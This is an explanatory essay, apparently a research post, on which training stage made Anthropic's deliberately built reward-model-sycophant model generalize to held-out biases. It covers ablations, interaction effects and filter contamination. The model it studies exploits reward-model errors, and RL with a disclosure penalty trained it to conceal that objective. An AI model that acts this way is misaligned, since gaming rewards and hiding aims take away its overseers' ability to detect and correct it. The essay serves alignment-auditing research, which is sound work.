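# Which training stage made models with a hidden reward-model objective generalize

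## How the model was trained, and why its stages are hard to separate

Reward models are programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training. A reward-model sycophant is a language model that does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows that users do not want it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the other five, although only the documents had mentioned those and nobody had shown it an example or rewarded it for exploiting them.

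Researchers use "generalization" to mean behaviour that extends beyond the cases in the training data. This model was trained on documents, then on example answers, then with reward, and its generalization could in principle come from any of these stages or a combination of them. Commercial chatbots go through the same kinds of training in roughly the same order, and the text they learn from contains much about how companies train chatbots. So it would be useful to know which stage can make a model that has read facts about reward tend to pursue it.

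### Reward models, imitation and reinforcement

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they give the model a large body of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to each word that actually comes next. The resulting model has learned many facts and can continue a recipe, a court ruling or a forum argument, but it does not yet answer questions as an assistant would.

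Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gets it part of the way there. Developers collect prompts with example responses and continue the same kind of training on those, so that the model learns to imitate the examples. For a prompt *x* and an example response made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, … (words or pieces of words), SFT minimizes

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

a sum that is small when the model gives every token of the example a high probability. The formula has no term for why somebody chose the example. If all the example answers about Python happen to name variables in an odd way, the model learns the odd naming along with everything else.

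In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of learning from examples. A scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The goal is to maximize the average reward over the model's responses. RL can therefore only strengthen behaviour that already occurs occasionally, because a model that never uses the odd naming, for example, is never rewarded for it.

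People are too slow and too expensive to rate every response, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to imitate human ratings and do the scoring. This arrangement is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the company's summary of the paper by Marks and colleagues, starts from the weak point of this arrangement, which is that the reward model makes mistakes that a chatbot could learn to exploit.

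This kind of problem predates chatbots. In a post on reward tampering, Anthropic describes an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game in which the player collects rewards at checkpoints along the course. The system never finished the race because it earned more by circling the checkpoints endlessly.

### Why the researchers wanted a known objective

Marks and colleagues wanted to practise alignment audits, which are investigations into whether a model pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. The difficulty with practising on an ordinary model is that nobody can mark the answer. So they made what the field calls a model organism, a model with a deliberately implanted flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a known defect in order to study it. With the objective fixed in advance, Anthropic explains, there are clear criteria for judging whether an auditor has found it.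 (Four teams then tried, without knowing how the model had come about.)

This plan depends on the model having the objective its makers meant to give it, which is harder to establish than it sounds. A model trained with rewards for chocolate in recipes might learn only to put chocolate in recipes, without any wider aim.

The researchers' answer is their choice of errors, which they call biases. One is that reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, as in an omelette. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows several others in a different model trained on the same documents: populations in brackets after the names of countries, pointless decimals (July has "31.0 days"), film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers, and encouragement to vote. Anthropic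 argues that these behaviors are linked only because the model has learned that they all receive high scores, and that a model that learns to exploit some biases and then exploits others must therefore be doing it for the score.

The researchers therefore reinforced 47 biases (the trained biases) and left five others (the held-out biases) out of everything except the documents. The model's behavior on the held-out biases is the evidence for a general objective.

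Words like "believes", "knows" and "wants" are shorthand in this literature. "The model believes reward models favour chocolate" means that it learned this claim in training and that the claim affects what it writes. "The model wants high scores" means that its behaviour changes with its information about what scores highly. Neither usage depends on whether Claude 3.5 Haiku has subjective experience.

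### Documents

For the first stage, Marks and colleagues invented a University of Oxford study that had supposedly uncovered the 52 biases. They had a language model write 522,670 documents set in a world where this study existed, such as academic papers, blog posts and webinar transcripts. That is about ten thousand documents per bias if spread evenly. Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on each document once, learning to predict the next token as in pretraining. The documents were ordinary prose, with no user or assistant. The paper calls this stage mid-training, though "document training" is a plainer description.

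The researchers put a short tag in front of every document. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that this was meant to prevent the model from revealing its goal when sampled with an empty prompt. A model trained on half a million documents about one subject will tend to write another when it has no prompt to follow. With the tag in place, the model learns that such documents follow the tag, and since the tag doesn't appear in ordinary use, the model mostly doesn't write them there. Marks and colleagues report that the finished model still revealed something about reward-model biases in 2.4% of samples from an empty prompt.

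The tag may also matter for the question of stages, because tying the documents to a marker that never occurs in conversations might make their facts slightly less likely to influence conversations. I know of no reason to think the effect is large, but the tag is a difference between the Haiku pipeline and the later Llama version, where Sheshadri and colleagues left it out.

Two of the biases, one trained and one held out, are useful to follow through the rest of the pipeline. The trained bias is that reward models score Python code higher if it names things in camelCase (`computeAverage`) instead of the conventional underscore style (`compute_average`). The held-out bias is that reward models score replies in Spanish higher if they contain a word for a colour. At the end of document training, the model has read many statements of both biases but has never had to act on either.

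### Demonstrations

For the next stage, SFT, the researchers needed example responses that exploit the biases, so they generated them with the document-trained model. They instructed it to maximize the score a reward model would give and to plan in a scratchpad before answering, then had it respond to ordinary user requests.

Suppose a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers. In its scratchpad, the model would note that the request calls for Python and that reward models favour camelCase in Python, and it would then define `computeAverage` in its answer. Before training on this exchange, the researchers deleted both the instruction and the scratchpad, leaving a plain request followed by working code with unconventional names and no mention of reward models. SFT on such pairs teaches the model to produce these answers without the instruction it previously needed.

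For the Spanish colour-word bias, the same procedure would produce unwanted examples. A document-trained model that is trying to maximize its score would probably add a word like *rojo* or *azul* to a Spanish reply, and SFT on that reply would then train the held-out bias. The researchers therefore removed every transcript in which a held-out bias could have applied, whether or not the model had applied it. For the colour-word bias, this meant removing every transcript with a reply in Spanish.

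The stricter rule makes sense because removing only the Spanish replies with colour words would have left only Spanish replies without them, and SFT would have taught the model to leave colours out of its Spanish. Removing the whole category leaves the model with no demonstration either way. This removed about a quarter of the transcripts, leaving 74,177 of 98,211.

With tens of thousands of transcripts, even a filter with a low error rate would let some examples of the held-out habit through. If a few hundred Spanish answers with stray colours remained, the model could have learned the habit by imitation. Anyone making a claim about generalization from this pipeline has to address this contamination problem.

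The model produced this stage's demonstrations when instructed to please reward models, and it could do so in these particular ways only because it had been trained on half a million documents listing them. Given the same instruction, the original Claude 3.5 Haiku would presumably write something long, polite and well formatted, with ordinary Python names. The demonstrations could not have existed in this form without the documents, so it is hard to separate what each contributed.

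To a model that hasn't trained on the documents, the quirks in the 74,177 demonstrations, such as chocolate omelettes and camelCase, are unrelated, and learning one doesn't help it predict another. After document training, every quirk matches a fact the model has already learned. One short description, roughly "the assistant gives answers that reward models score highly", then covers all of them, and it also covers colour words in Spanish. Only measurement can show whether SFT teaches the model this description or each quirk separately, since both would fit the training data equally well.

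### Reinforcement

The last stage was 100 steps of RL, each of which sampled responses, scored them and updated the parameters. The researchers had made up the 52 biases, and no actual reward model has them, so they simulated one that does. The simulated reward went up when a response applied one of the 47 trained biases. It also included a large penalty for disclosure, meaning a response in which the model admitted what it was doing. A quarter of the prompts were adversarial attempts to extract such an admission.

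The penalty was added because, as Anthropic reports, the model readily said by default that it wanted high scores, which would have made the audit uninteresting. The documents may also have contributed to the concealment. One of the 52 biases, as Sheshadri and colleagues describe it, is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses acknowledging that flaws in RLHF might affect a language model's behaviour. A model that has learned this, and that does whatever reward models score highly, already has a reason to conceal its objective. It is therefore hard to tell which stage produced the secrecy, as it is with the sycophancy, though the evidence is of a different kind.

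After SFT, the model already writes camelCase names such as `computeAverage` fairly often. This stage makes them more frequent because they receive a higher simulated reward. SFT matters here because it ensures there are camelCase samples to reward from the first step.

Adding a colour word such as *azul* to a Spanish reply did not change its reward, so RL can only have increased colour words indirectly. This could have happened in at least two ways. RL may have strengthened a general disposition to do what scores highly, and colour words may have increased as part of that disposition. Alternatively, because RL rewards whole responses rather than the specific words that earned the reward, it may have reinforced colour words that appeared in the same Spanish replies as a trained bias. This second route requires colour words and trained biases to appear together more often than chance, as one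 would expect in a model that is already partly sycophantic. I would guess that the effect is minor over 100 steps, but it means that RL can still reinforce a bias left out of the reward.

### Habits and objectives

Everything so far depends on the difference between aiming to do what reward models score highly and having learned the particular habits they scored highly. Suppose one model has learned 47 separate habits, such as using camelCase in Python and putting chocolate in recipes. Another has learned a single rule, to do what reward models score highly, and uses facts from the documents to work out what that is. Both would write `computeAverage` when asked for Python code. Their behaviour can be identical on all 47 trained biases, in which case testing on those biases can't tell them apart.

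The two models respond differently when the request is in Spanish. The model with 47 habits has none for Spanish requests, so it writes normal Spanish, while the model with the rule finds what the rule calls for in Spanish and adds a colour.

Normal Spanish replies sometimes mention colours, for example when the subject is traffic lights. The test should therefore measure how much more often the model mentions colours in Spanish than it did before any of this training. Because the biases are arbitrary, a model that had only developed a general tendency to add odd embellishments should not pass. There are many ways to embellish a Spanish reply, and a general tendency would not favour colours.

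I think the inference from held-out behaviour to an objective is good but not conclusive, because the 52 biases have two things in common. According to the documents, reward models favour them and language models trained with RLHF exhibit them, and the documents repeat the second point many times. A model might put colours in its Spanish because colours score well, or because it has learned that AI assistants do this and it is an AI assistant. In the second case, the model would be conforming to a description of itself, not pursuing a high score, but it would still pass the held-out test.

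Marks and colleagues also ran a test in which the prompt introduced reward-model preferences that no document had mentioned. A model that only imitates the assistants in the documents would have nothing to imitate there. The two readings also have different implications for the training stages, since documents could produce self-description more or less alone, while a taste for reward, if the model has one, more plausibly needs some training in which the model acts on what it has read.

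### Where the generalization could have come from

There are, then, three candidates for what makes the finished model put colour words in its Spanish.

- **The stated facts.** Reading that reward models favour something, or that assistants do it, may be enough to make a model do it to some extent. Later training would then mostly polish behaviour that was already there.
- **The demonstrations.** Imitating tens of thousands of answers that all happen to please reward models may teach the model to please reward models, including on occasions the answers never touched.
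- **The reinforcement.** Being paid for exploiting known errors may turn a loose collection of habits into something more like a goal, which then extends to errors that never paid.

It may also be that no stage has much effect without another, which the pipeline makes hard to determine. Write *h* for the rate at which a model applies the held-out biases, and D, S and R for documents, SFT and RL. Each stage can be present or absent, so there are eight possible models, but the pipeline includes only four of them: the original model, D, D+S and D+S+R. Measuring *h* for these four gives three differences, which are not necessarily the separate contributions of the three stages. For example, *h*(D+S) − *h*(D) is the effect of SFT on a model that has already read the documents, using demonstrations that such a model wrote, and SFT by itself might have a different effect.

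Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the original model applies the held-out biases 5% of the time, that training on either the documents or the demonstrations alone leaves this rate unchanged, and that training on both raises it to 40%. Measurements taken after each stage would show the whole 35-point increase at the SFT stage, which would make SFT look solely responsible, even though the demonstrations would have had no effect without the documents. Because the increase depends on the combination, no way of dividing it between the two stages is more correct than another.

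Of the four models that the pipeline skips, three (S, R and S+R) have no documents in their history. The link between Spanish and colour words is invented and stated only in the documents, so a model that was not trained on them should stay roughly at the baseline. We don't need an experiment to show that the documents are necessary in this sense. These runs are still useful, because if a model rose above the baseline without the documents, the behaviour must have come from somewhere else, and contamination would be the first explanation to check. The researchers would have to take the demonstrations from another source, such as a model that was trained on the documents.

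The fourth is D+R, documents followed directly by reinforcement learning (RL), with no demonstrations in between. It would be strong evidence on whether imitation contributes anything of its own or just supplies behaviour for RL to reward. It is also harder to run than the others, because a document-trained model that rarely exploits a bias unprompted would produce very little behaviour to reward.

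## Exploitation rates after each training stage

Marks and colleagues tested the model before this training and after each of its three stages. They mainly measured how often it applied the biases when answering ordinary chat requests. They also tested whether it followed reward-model preferences it had just read about.

### Biases in ordinary answers

The exploitation rate of a bias is

(responses that apply the bias) ÷ (responses with an opportunity to apply it).

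Most replies contain no recipe and no Spanish, and counting them would push every rate towards zero.

Another language model grades the responses. Sheshadri and colleagues published the grading instructions for their own version of the experiment. The grader uses one prompt to identify which biases had a clear opportunity to appear and a separate prompt to identify which ones the response applied. Any reply in Spanish counts as an opportunity for the colour-word bias, whatever its subject. About a dozen of the biases consist of leaving out something that reward models supposedly penalize, such as the scientific names of plants or advice to see a doctor. The grader counts these biases as applied when the response omits something a reader would normally expect, so even the original Haiku applies some of them, for instance when it writes about roses without giving the Latin name.

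The grader also makes mistakes. Suppose that it recognizes a share *t* of real applications and wrongly reports one in a share *f* of the other responses. A model with a true rate *r* then gets a measured rate of

*t r* + *f* (1 − *r*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*) *r*.

Subtracting one stage's rate from another's cancels *f* and leaves the true difference multiplied by *t* − *f*. With *t* at 90% and *f* at 10%, a true rise of 35 points would appear as 28. Consistent errors like these do little harm when comparing the same biases across stages, but more when comparing different biases. A colour word is easier to spot than, say, an avoidance of formal language, and a bias that is hard to grade will appear to rise less.

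### Preferences that appear only in the prompt

In the other test, the prompt contains several news articles. One of them reports a preference that no training document mentioned, for example that reward models give higher scores to answers with bullet points. The user then asks about a different article. A model that answers with bullet points may be acting on the reported preference, but it may also use bullet points by default or tend to follow any suggestion it reads.

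The researchers repeated the test with the same kind of preference attributed to four other entities, including an academic reviewer and a mathematician. The in-context sycophancy score is the rate at which the model follows the preference when it is attributed to reward models, minus the rate when it is attributed to the other entities. Subtracting removes the effect of general tendencies, such as favoring bullet points, that raise both rates.

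Sheshadri and colleagues report that this difference grew by 11 percentage points over Haiku's training. The increase is evidence that Haiku wasn't merely imitating the assistants in the documents, but because it covers all of training, it doesn't show which stage was responsible.

The score also has a weakness, because a model could take a reward model's preference as a hint about what users like and follow it to please the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this problem belief transfer in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained models to please one authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, and then taught them what a different authority preferred. The models often inferred that their own authority would want the same, and the researchers therefore taught them that the two authorities wanted opposite things. A mathematician with no stake in the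 conversation doesn't provide that conflict, so some of the 11 points could come from a model that is still trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues also kept preferences out of the prompt because a model may disbelieve an odd claim there, and a capable model may recognize the claim as a test. Either would make the score harder to interpret.

### The rates, stage by stage

The exploitation rates do allow a comparison between stages. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

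| Model tested | Trained biases | Change | Held-out biases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | | 17% | |
| After documents | 21% | −2 | 20% | +3 |
| After SFT | 33% | +12 | 34% | +14 |
| After RL | 37% | +4 | 45% | +11 |

The exploitation rate on held-out biases rose by 28 points in total. Subtracting each stage's rate from the next gives increases of 3 points after training on the documents, 14 (half of the total) after SFT, where the model imitated examples, and 11 after RL. The final model still exploited fewer than half of its opportunities, so "does whatever reward models score highly" describes a fairly loose tendency.

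Training on half a million documents barely changed how often the model applied the biases, but it improved the model's answers to questions about them. Marks and colleagues found that the probability the model assigned to the correct answers rose from 42% to 90%. Because the biases are invented, the starting value of 42% suggests that the answers can be partly guessed. After document training, the model could correctly answer that reward models favour colour words in Spanish, for example, but its own Spanish writing changed little.

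Højmark and colleagues found the same gap in their early experiments. Document training reliably taught a model a claim, as direct questions showed, but the model often failed to recall it while working on a task. They then dropped the tag that marks synthetic documents, because they say training with it partly suppresses the facts wherever the tag is absent, and stopped mixing in ordinary text. Haiku's 3 points may therefore understate what the same documents could have done without the tag, though Højmark and colleagues made both changes together and recall stayed low on some tasks even afterwards.

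### Why SFT stopped at about a third

The demonstrations applied the trained biases at a rate of 31%. After SFT, the model applied them at 33%. The closeness of the two figures is what one would expect from imitation. Suppose that a share *q* of the relevant examples contains a habit and that the model produces it with probability *p*. Leaving everything else aside, the average training loss is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

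which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A model that imitates examples with the habit in 31% of cases has no reason to adopt it in 60%.

Even when instructed to maximize its score, the document-trained model exploited only 31% of its opportunities. Answering a question about one bias is evidently much easier than recalling which of 52 biases apply while helping someone with their code. The low rates in the table therefore do not establish reluctance, since a model could aim for high scores and still fail to recall most of the ways to get them.

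There is no *q* for held-out biases because the filter removed the relevant transcripts. If SFT had taught only the habits in the examples, the rate on held-out biases should have stayed near 20%. It rose to 34%, a slightly larger gain than on the biases in the examples. The model may have learned to answer plain requests as it had previously answered requests that came with the instruction. If so, its new rate on held-out biases should match its earlier rate on them with the instruction. Researchers could look for that earlier rate in the roughly 24,000 discarded transcripts. Alternatively, the filter may have missed some examples, which the model then imitated. Training runs that skip a stage can help check this.

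### Why held-out biases gained more from RL

RL rewarded exploitation of only the trained biases, yet the exploitation rate rose by 11 points for the held-out biases and by 4 points for the trained ones.

The larger increase for held-out biases is surprising. If RL strengthened a general disposition to please reward models, exploitation of both groups should have risen, and exploitation of the trained biases should have risen more because RL rewarded it directly. A general objective explains why exploitation of the held-out biases rose, but the larger increase must come from differences between the particular biases in each group, or from chance.

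One such difference could be how much room the rates had to rise. A group averages 33% if the model applies every bias a third of the time, but also if it always applies a third of the biases and never applies the rest. RL could do almost nothing with the second kind of group, because the model already applies some of the biases every time and produces no samples of the others to reward. Five held-out biases that were all near 34% would have had plenty of room to rise.

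Højmark and colleagues express their gaps in log-odds for a related reason. The log-odds of a rate *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and a rise from 90% to 95% is larger on this scale than one from 50% to 55%. In log-odds, the RL gain is 0.46 for held-out biases and 0.18 for trained ones. The conversion could not remove this gap because the two averages were nearly equal before RL, at 34% and 33%. It would help only if applied to each bias separately before averaging.

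The table also gives a rough measure of how far the two groups drift apart when they are treated the same. The documents described both the trained and the held-out biases, so the groups were not treated differently until SFT. Even so, one group fell by 2 points over document training and the other rose by 3, a difference of 5 points. The difference during RL was 7 points, and the extra 2 points are too small a gap to base a theory of reinforcement on.

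### How much five biases can carry

How certain the 11-point rise is depends on what the margin of error is meant to cover. Sheshadri and colleagues used 100 requests per bias in their own evaluation. At that number, five biases give 500 responses, and the textbook formula for a 95% interval gives a margin of about ±4 points for a rate of 34%. This margin measures how much the rate might change if the same model answered 500 new requests about the same five biases.

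A claim that the model generalizes to unseen biases covers all the biases the researchers might have held out, and these five are only a sample of them. The 100 responses about Spanish colour words all test the same bias, so they partly repeat one observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the standard error by cluster when questions come in related groups. On one reading-comprehension test, where several questions share a passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

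The effect can be larger still when the clusters are few and large. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of responses per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation within a cluster. With 100 responses per bias and a modest correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 21. The 500 responses then give about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the uncertainty grows from ±4 points to ±19.

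That is too pessimistic for a comparison between stages, because the same five biases appear on both sides, and a bias that is easy to apply before RL is also easy after it. For such cases, Miller advises taking the difference on each item first and then measuring how much the differences vary. The conclusion then depends on the results for each bias, as two invented examples show. If RL had raised the five rates by 13, 12, 11, 10 and 9 points, the average rise would be 11, with a 95% interval of about ±2, and the model would have learned something general. If it had raised them by 35, 15, 5, 0 and 0 points, the average would also be 11, but the interval would be about ±18 and would include zero, and the model might have learned only one or two new behaviors.

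Even these intervals understate the uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and reports that they fail on clustered questions in particular. According to *GYROval*, cluster-based standard errors usually require at least about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12%.

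A more direct remedy is to change which biases are held out, and Marks and colleagues made two further splits. A bias keeps its baseline, its difficulty and the grader's reliability on it when it moves between the trained and held-out sets. A gain on held-out biases that appears in every split therefore can't be due to a lucky choice of five. If held-out biases have an advantage over trained ones that disappears under a new split, the advantage came from the particular biases in each set. However, if each split holds out five, three splits test at most 15 different biases as held-out, well below 50.

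Evidence also suggests that the choice of held-out items matters a lot. In a similar design, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading voyages, then fine-tuned them on examples that involved only five of its seven clauses. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated text instead of the charter documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The paper also invented a dialect of Python and demonstrated four of its rules while holding out four others. Compliance with the held-out rules fell during fine-tuning at every model size tested.

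The model that produced those demonstrations wasn't trying to please anyone, which may explain why they generalized less to new cases than Haiku's did. Still, the fall in the Python setting shows that SFT doesn't always raise the exploitation rate on held-out items, even when the model has read documents about all of them.

### Gains that appear a stage later

Even if all the percentages in the table were exact, the differences between stages would show only when exploitation increased, not which stage caused it, because an earlier stage may have made a later increase possible.

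Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) give a clear example of this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using small models and artificial arithmetic problems. The problems had the same underlying arithmetic in two settings, much as the same sum can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. All the models received the same RL, half of it on the less familiar setting, but they differed in how much of their pretraining data came from that setting. This data included only the setting's simplest problems. RL failed to transfer the skill when the share was 0% or 0.1%, but at 1% it transferred the skill even to problems ten times as long as the pretraining examples. Someone who measured performance on the long problems only before and after RL would credit RL with the gain and could not see that it depended on a small amount of pretraining data.

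A training method can give worse results before RL but better results after it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a small model worked solutions to puzzles in a separate block after pretraining with mixing them into pretraining and RL. The model with the separate block was ahead before RL, but the best mixed models were ahead afterward. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar reversal one stage later, in which SFT on more varied examples gave a score 5% lower before RL and almost 6% higher after it.

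*MidTool* (2026) may be the closest parallel on generalization. It concerns models that learn to use software tools, some of which had an extra stage of training on tool-related text before RL. These models started RL with higher rewards, but the others gradually caught up. The models with the extra stage still did clearly better on benchmarks outside the training environment, which RL had not rewarded.

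These studies measure skills, and a disposition to please reward models may develop differently. But Haiku's documents must have had a delayed effect of this kind. If the filter worked, the 25 points that the held-out biases gained after document training also depended on the documents, although subtracting the scores before and after each stage credits the documents with only 3. It is less clear how to divide those 25 points between SFT and RL. The 11-point gain during RL doesn't show whether RL could only extend what the demonstrations had started or could have produced most of the 25 points without them.

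## Runs with a training stage left out

An ablation repeats an experiment with one component removed, to see what that component contributed. Marks and colleagues report three ablations of the Haiku pipeline in an appendix. They skipped the documents in one, SFT in another, and both in the third, which went straight to RL. The table shows these runs alongside the measurements they took after each stage of the full pipeline.

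| Documents | SFT | RL | Exploitation rate on held-out biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 17% |
| yes | no | no | 20% |
| yes | yes | no | 34% |
| yes | yes | yes | 45% |
| no | yes | yes | 20% |
| yes | no | yes | rose, in a run with several other changes |
| no | no | yes | the model learned little |

The only combination missing is SFT alone, which the run without documents passed through on its way to RL.

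Ideally, an ablation removes one training stage and changes nothing else. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour to stages of its development, sets out a protocol for this. Researchers return to the last checkpoint before that stage and run the following stage from there, with the same data, settings and schedule.

Even this protocol cannot entirely remove the influence of Haiku's documents, because the ablated model learns to imitate demonstrations that must come from a model trained on them.

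### Post-training without the documents

The model trained with SFT and RL but not on the documents exploited held-out biases 20% of the time, 3 percentage points more than the original Haiku. A result this close to the baseline is expected, since only the documents mention these biases.

The model also learned the trained biases less well, which is harder to explain because the demonstrations show those biases directly. Imitation pulls a model towards the 31% rate in the examples with or without the documents, but the documents may have helped Haiku get there faster. Without them, a model has to work out from scattered examples that it should add chocolate to recipes, instead of just starting to use a fact it has already learned. RL would then widen the gap, because a model with weaker habits produces fewer responses that earn a reward.

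The in-context sycophancy score did not follow this pattern. This score compares how readily a model follows a new preference attributed to reward models with how readily it follows the same preference attributed to others. The score rose over training even in the model that had never seen the documents, and Marks and colleagues cannot explain why.

Subliminal learning is one possible explanation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes prompting a model to be obsessed with cats and having it continue sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too, although the numbers contain no mention of them. Similarly, a model instructed to maximize its reward-model score wrote Haiku's demonstrations, and the researchers then deleted the instruction. Some of that model's deference to reward models might have passed to Haiku in this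 way. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters, so the explanation may fail if Anthropic trained Haiku differently.

A more mundane possibility is that the adversarial prompts in RL, which are meant to make the model admit its objective, also made it more responsive to any mention of reward models. Either way, the result makes the in-context score weaker evidence about the documents. A rise in that score after the full pipeline may still show that Haiku defers to reward models in particular, but some of that deference can evidently develop without training on any of the 522,670 documents.

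### How the effects combine

For held-out biases, four of the rates form a two-by-two comparison if SFT and RL count together as post-training.

| | No post-training | SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| **No documents** | 17% | 20% |
| **Documents** | 20% | 45% |

The following arithmetic uses the researchers' rates but is not theirs. Documents alone add 3 points to the original 17%, and post-training alone also adds 3. If the two effects simply added up, the full pipeline would reach 23%. It reached 45%, and the excess is the interaction:

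45 − 20 − 20 + 17 = 22 points.

So 22 of the 28 points that the full pipeline gained appear only when the model gets both documents and post-training. Adding the documents gains 3 points for the original model and 25 for a model that also gets post-training. Likewise, post-training gains 3 points without the documents and 25 with them. The average, 14 points each, matches neither what a developer would gain by adding one ingredient to the original model (3) nor what they would lose by removing one from the full pipeline (25).

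Adding the two separate increases predicts a rate of 23%, multiplying them (20/17 each) predicts 23.5%, and adding them in log-odds predicts 23.4%. The observed rate is more than 20 points above all three predictions, so the interaction isn't an artefact of adding effects that actually multiply.

Sampling error is less of a concern for the 22-point figure than for the individual gains, but it is larger than it looks because the figure combines four rates. If each rate came from 500 responses, the margin of error would be about ±7 points. That margin doesn't account for the choice of the five biases or for chance variation between training runs.

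The document tag matters more, because it may have partly suppressed the facts in conversation. Without it, training on documents alone might have taken the model above 20%. If the other three rates stayed the same, each extra point would reduce the interaction by one point, so a documents-only rate of 30% would leave an interaction of 12 points. The interaction would disappear only at 42%, which seems far above 20%. But some of the other rates would probably change too, because a model that could recall the facts more easily would also be different at the start of post-training.

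Sam Marks wrote in a comment on Anthropic's announcement that training on the documents did not by itself make the model exploit the biases. He said the team needed a second phase that reinforced some of those biases.

The pattern is even clearer in other models. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented characters that each had two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. The researchers trained two openly available models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only one of the character's behaviours, which for Ducky was the duck-like explanations.

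Models trained on only the documents never showed the other behaviour, and neither did models given only the fine-tuning. With both, the rate was between 23% and 93%, depending on the character and the model. The interaction accounts for the whole effect, since the rate was also zero with neither. The estimates are rough because each rests on ten questions asked ten times, and because the questions invite the behaviour (one asks a character that loves acacias for its favourite tree), whereas Haiku had to put colour words into Spanish replies about anything. The experiment with the characters had no reinforcement stage, so it shows that documents and fine-tuning by imitation can interact strongly without RL.

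### Examples that slip through the filter

The interaction would be weaker evidence if the demonstrations had contained the held-out biases. The researchers removed 24,034 transcripts in which such a bias could have applied. If their filter missed 2% of the relevant transcripts, about 490 would remain, or roughly 100 per bias. If the model that wrote them applied the held-out biases as often as the trained ones, about 30 of each 100 would show the bias. That may be enough to teach a model something. *Taken out of context* (2023) used 50 demonstrations per chatbot to deliberately teach models the habits of invented chatbots.

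The run without documents rules out the simplest version of this objection, that contamination alone accounts for the 28-point increase. A model trained on the same demonstrations would have imitated the same stray examples, but post-training without documents raised the held-out rate by only 3 points.

It could still have contributed in combination with the documents. A model that has read thousands of times that colour words in Spanish score well may need only a few examples to start using them, while a model that has never read this might learn nothing from the same examples. This effect would also require both the documents and the examples, so it would produce the same interaction, and the ablation can't distinguish it from generalization.

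The rate after SFT is also inconclusive. If the filter missed transcripts at random, the ones it missed would include replies with and without the bias in the proportions the writer produced, and imitating them would pull the model towards roughly 31%, close to the observed 34%. A filter that mainly missed replies without the bias would pull the rate down, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect this happened in their Llama version. But imitation can't easily explain the further rise to 45% during RL, because the model was no longer learning from the demonstrations by then.

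A more informative experiment would clean the demonstrations with a stricter filter, add known numbers of stray examples, say 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 per bias, and train the document-trained model on each version. If the held-out rate stayed near 34% with no stray examples, the original result would not depend on contamination. If the rate climbed steeply between 0 and 100, the original result would be in doubt.

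Subliminal learning is harder to filter out than ordinary contamination because it needs no recognizable example. The model that wrote the demonstrations had a habit of putting colours in Spanish, which could in principle leave traces in its English answers. The run without documents also limits how much this could explain, but less tightly than it does for ordinary contamination. Kim and Choi (2026) note in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work links such transfer to the teacher and student sharing a starting point or having similar outputs. In the full pipeline, the student was the same model that wrote the demonstrations, without the instruction. In the run without documents, it was the original Haiku, which is slightly less closely related to that model.

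It is debatable whether this kind of transfer would be a rival explanation. If SFT taught the model to behave without the instruction as it had behaved with it, the model acquired a tendency to do what reward models rate highly, even beyond the demonstrated cases. That is close to what the researchers mean by generalization, although the tendency would have come from the deleted instruction rather than from the model learning what its 47 habits had in common.

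### Whether the documents only made the habits easier to learn

Another objection is that the documents may have helped the model learn the 47 trained biases. The model trained without the documents did worse on those biases, so it may have learned them too weakly to generalize.

Weak learning can't be the main reason that the ablated model failed on held-out biases. However well it had learned the camelCase and chocolate omelette biases, its training included nothing about mentioning colours in Spanish responses. Hahm and colleagues' results support this, since fine-tuning without documents increased the behaviour shown in the examples but left the character's other behaviour at zero.

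The objection does affect how to read the 25-point gap between the full pipeline and the run without documents. Part of the gap may arise because the documents helped the model learn the trained biases, since a model that exploits those more consistently may also be more inclined to exploit biases in general. To isolate this effect, the researchers could train the document-free model for longer, until it matches the full model on the trained biases, and train another model with documents for less time, until it matches the original document-free model on them. The second comparison is more useful because it would show how far a model that knows all 52 biases generalizes when it has learned the trained ones only moderately well.

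### Reinforcement without demonstrations

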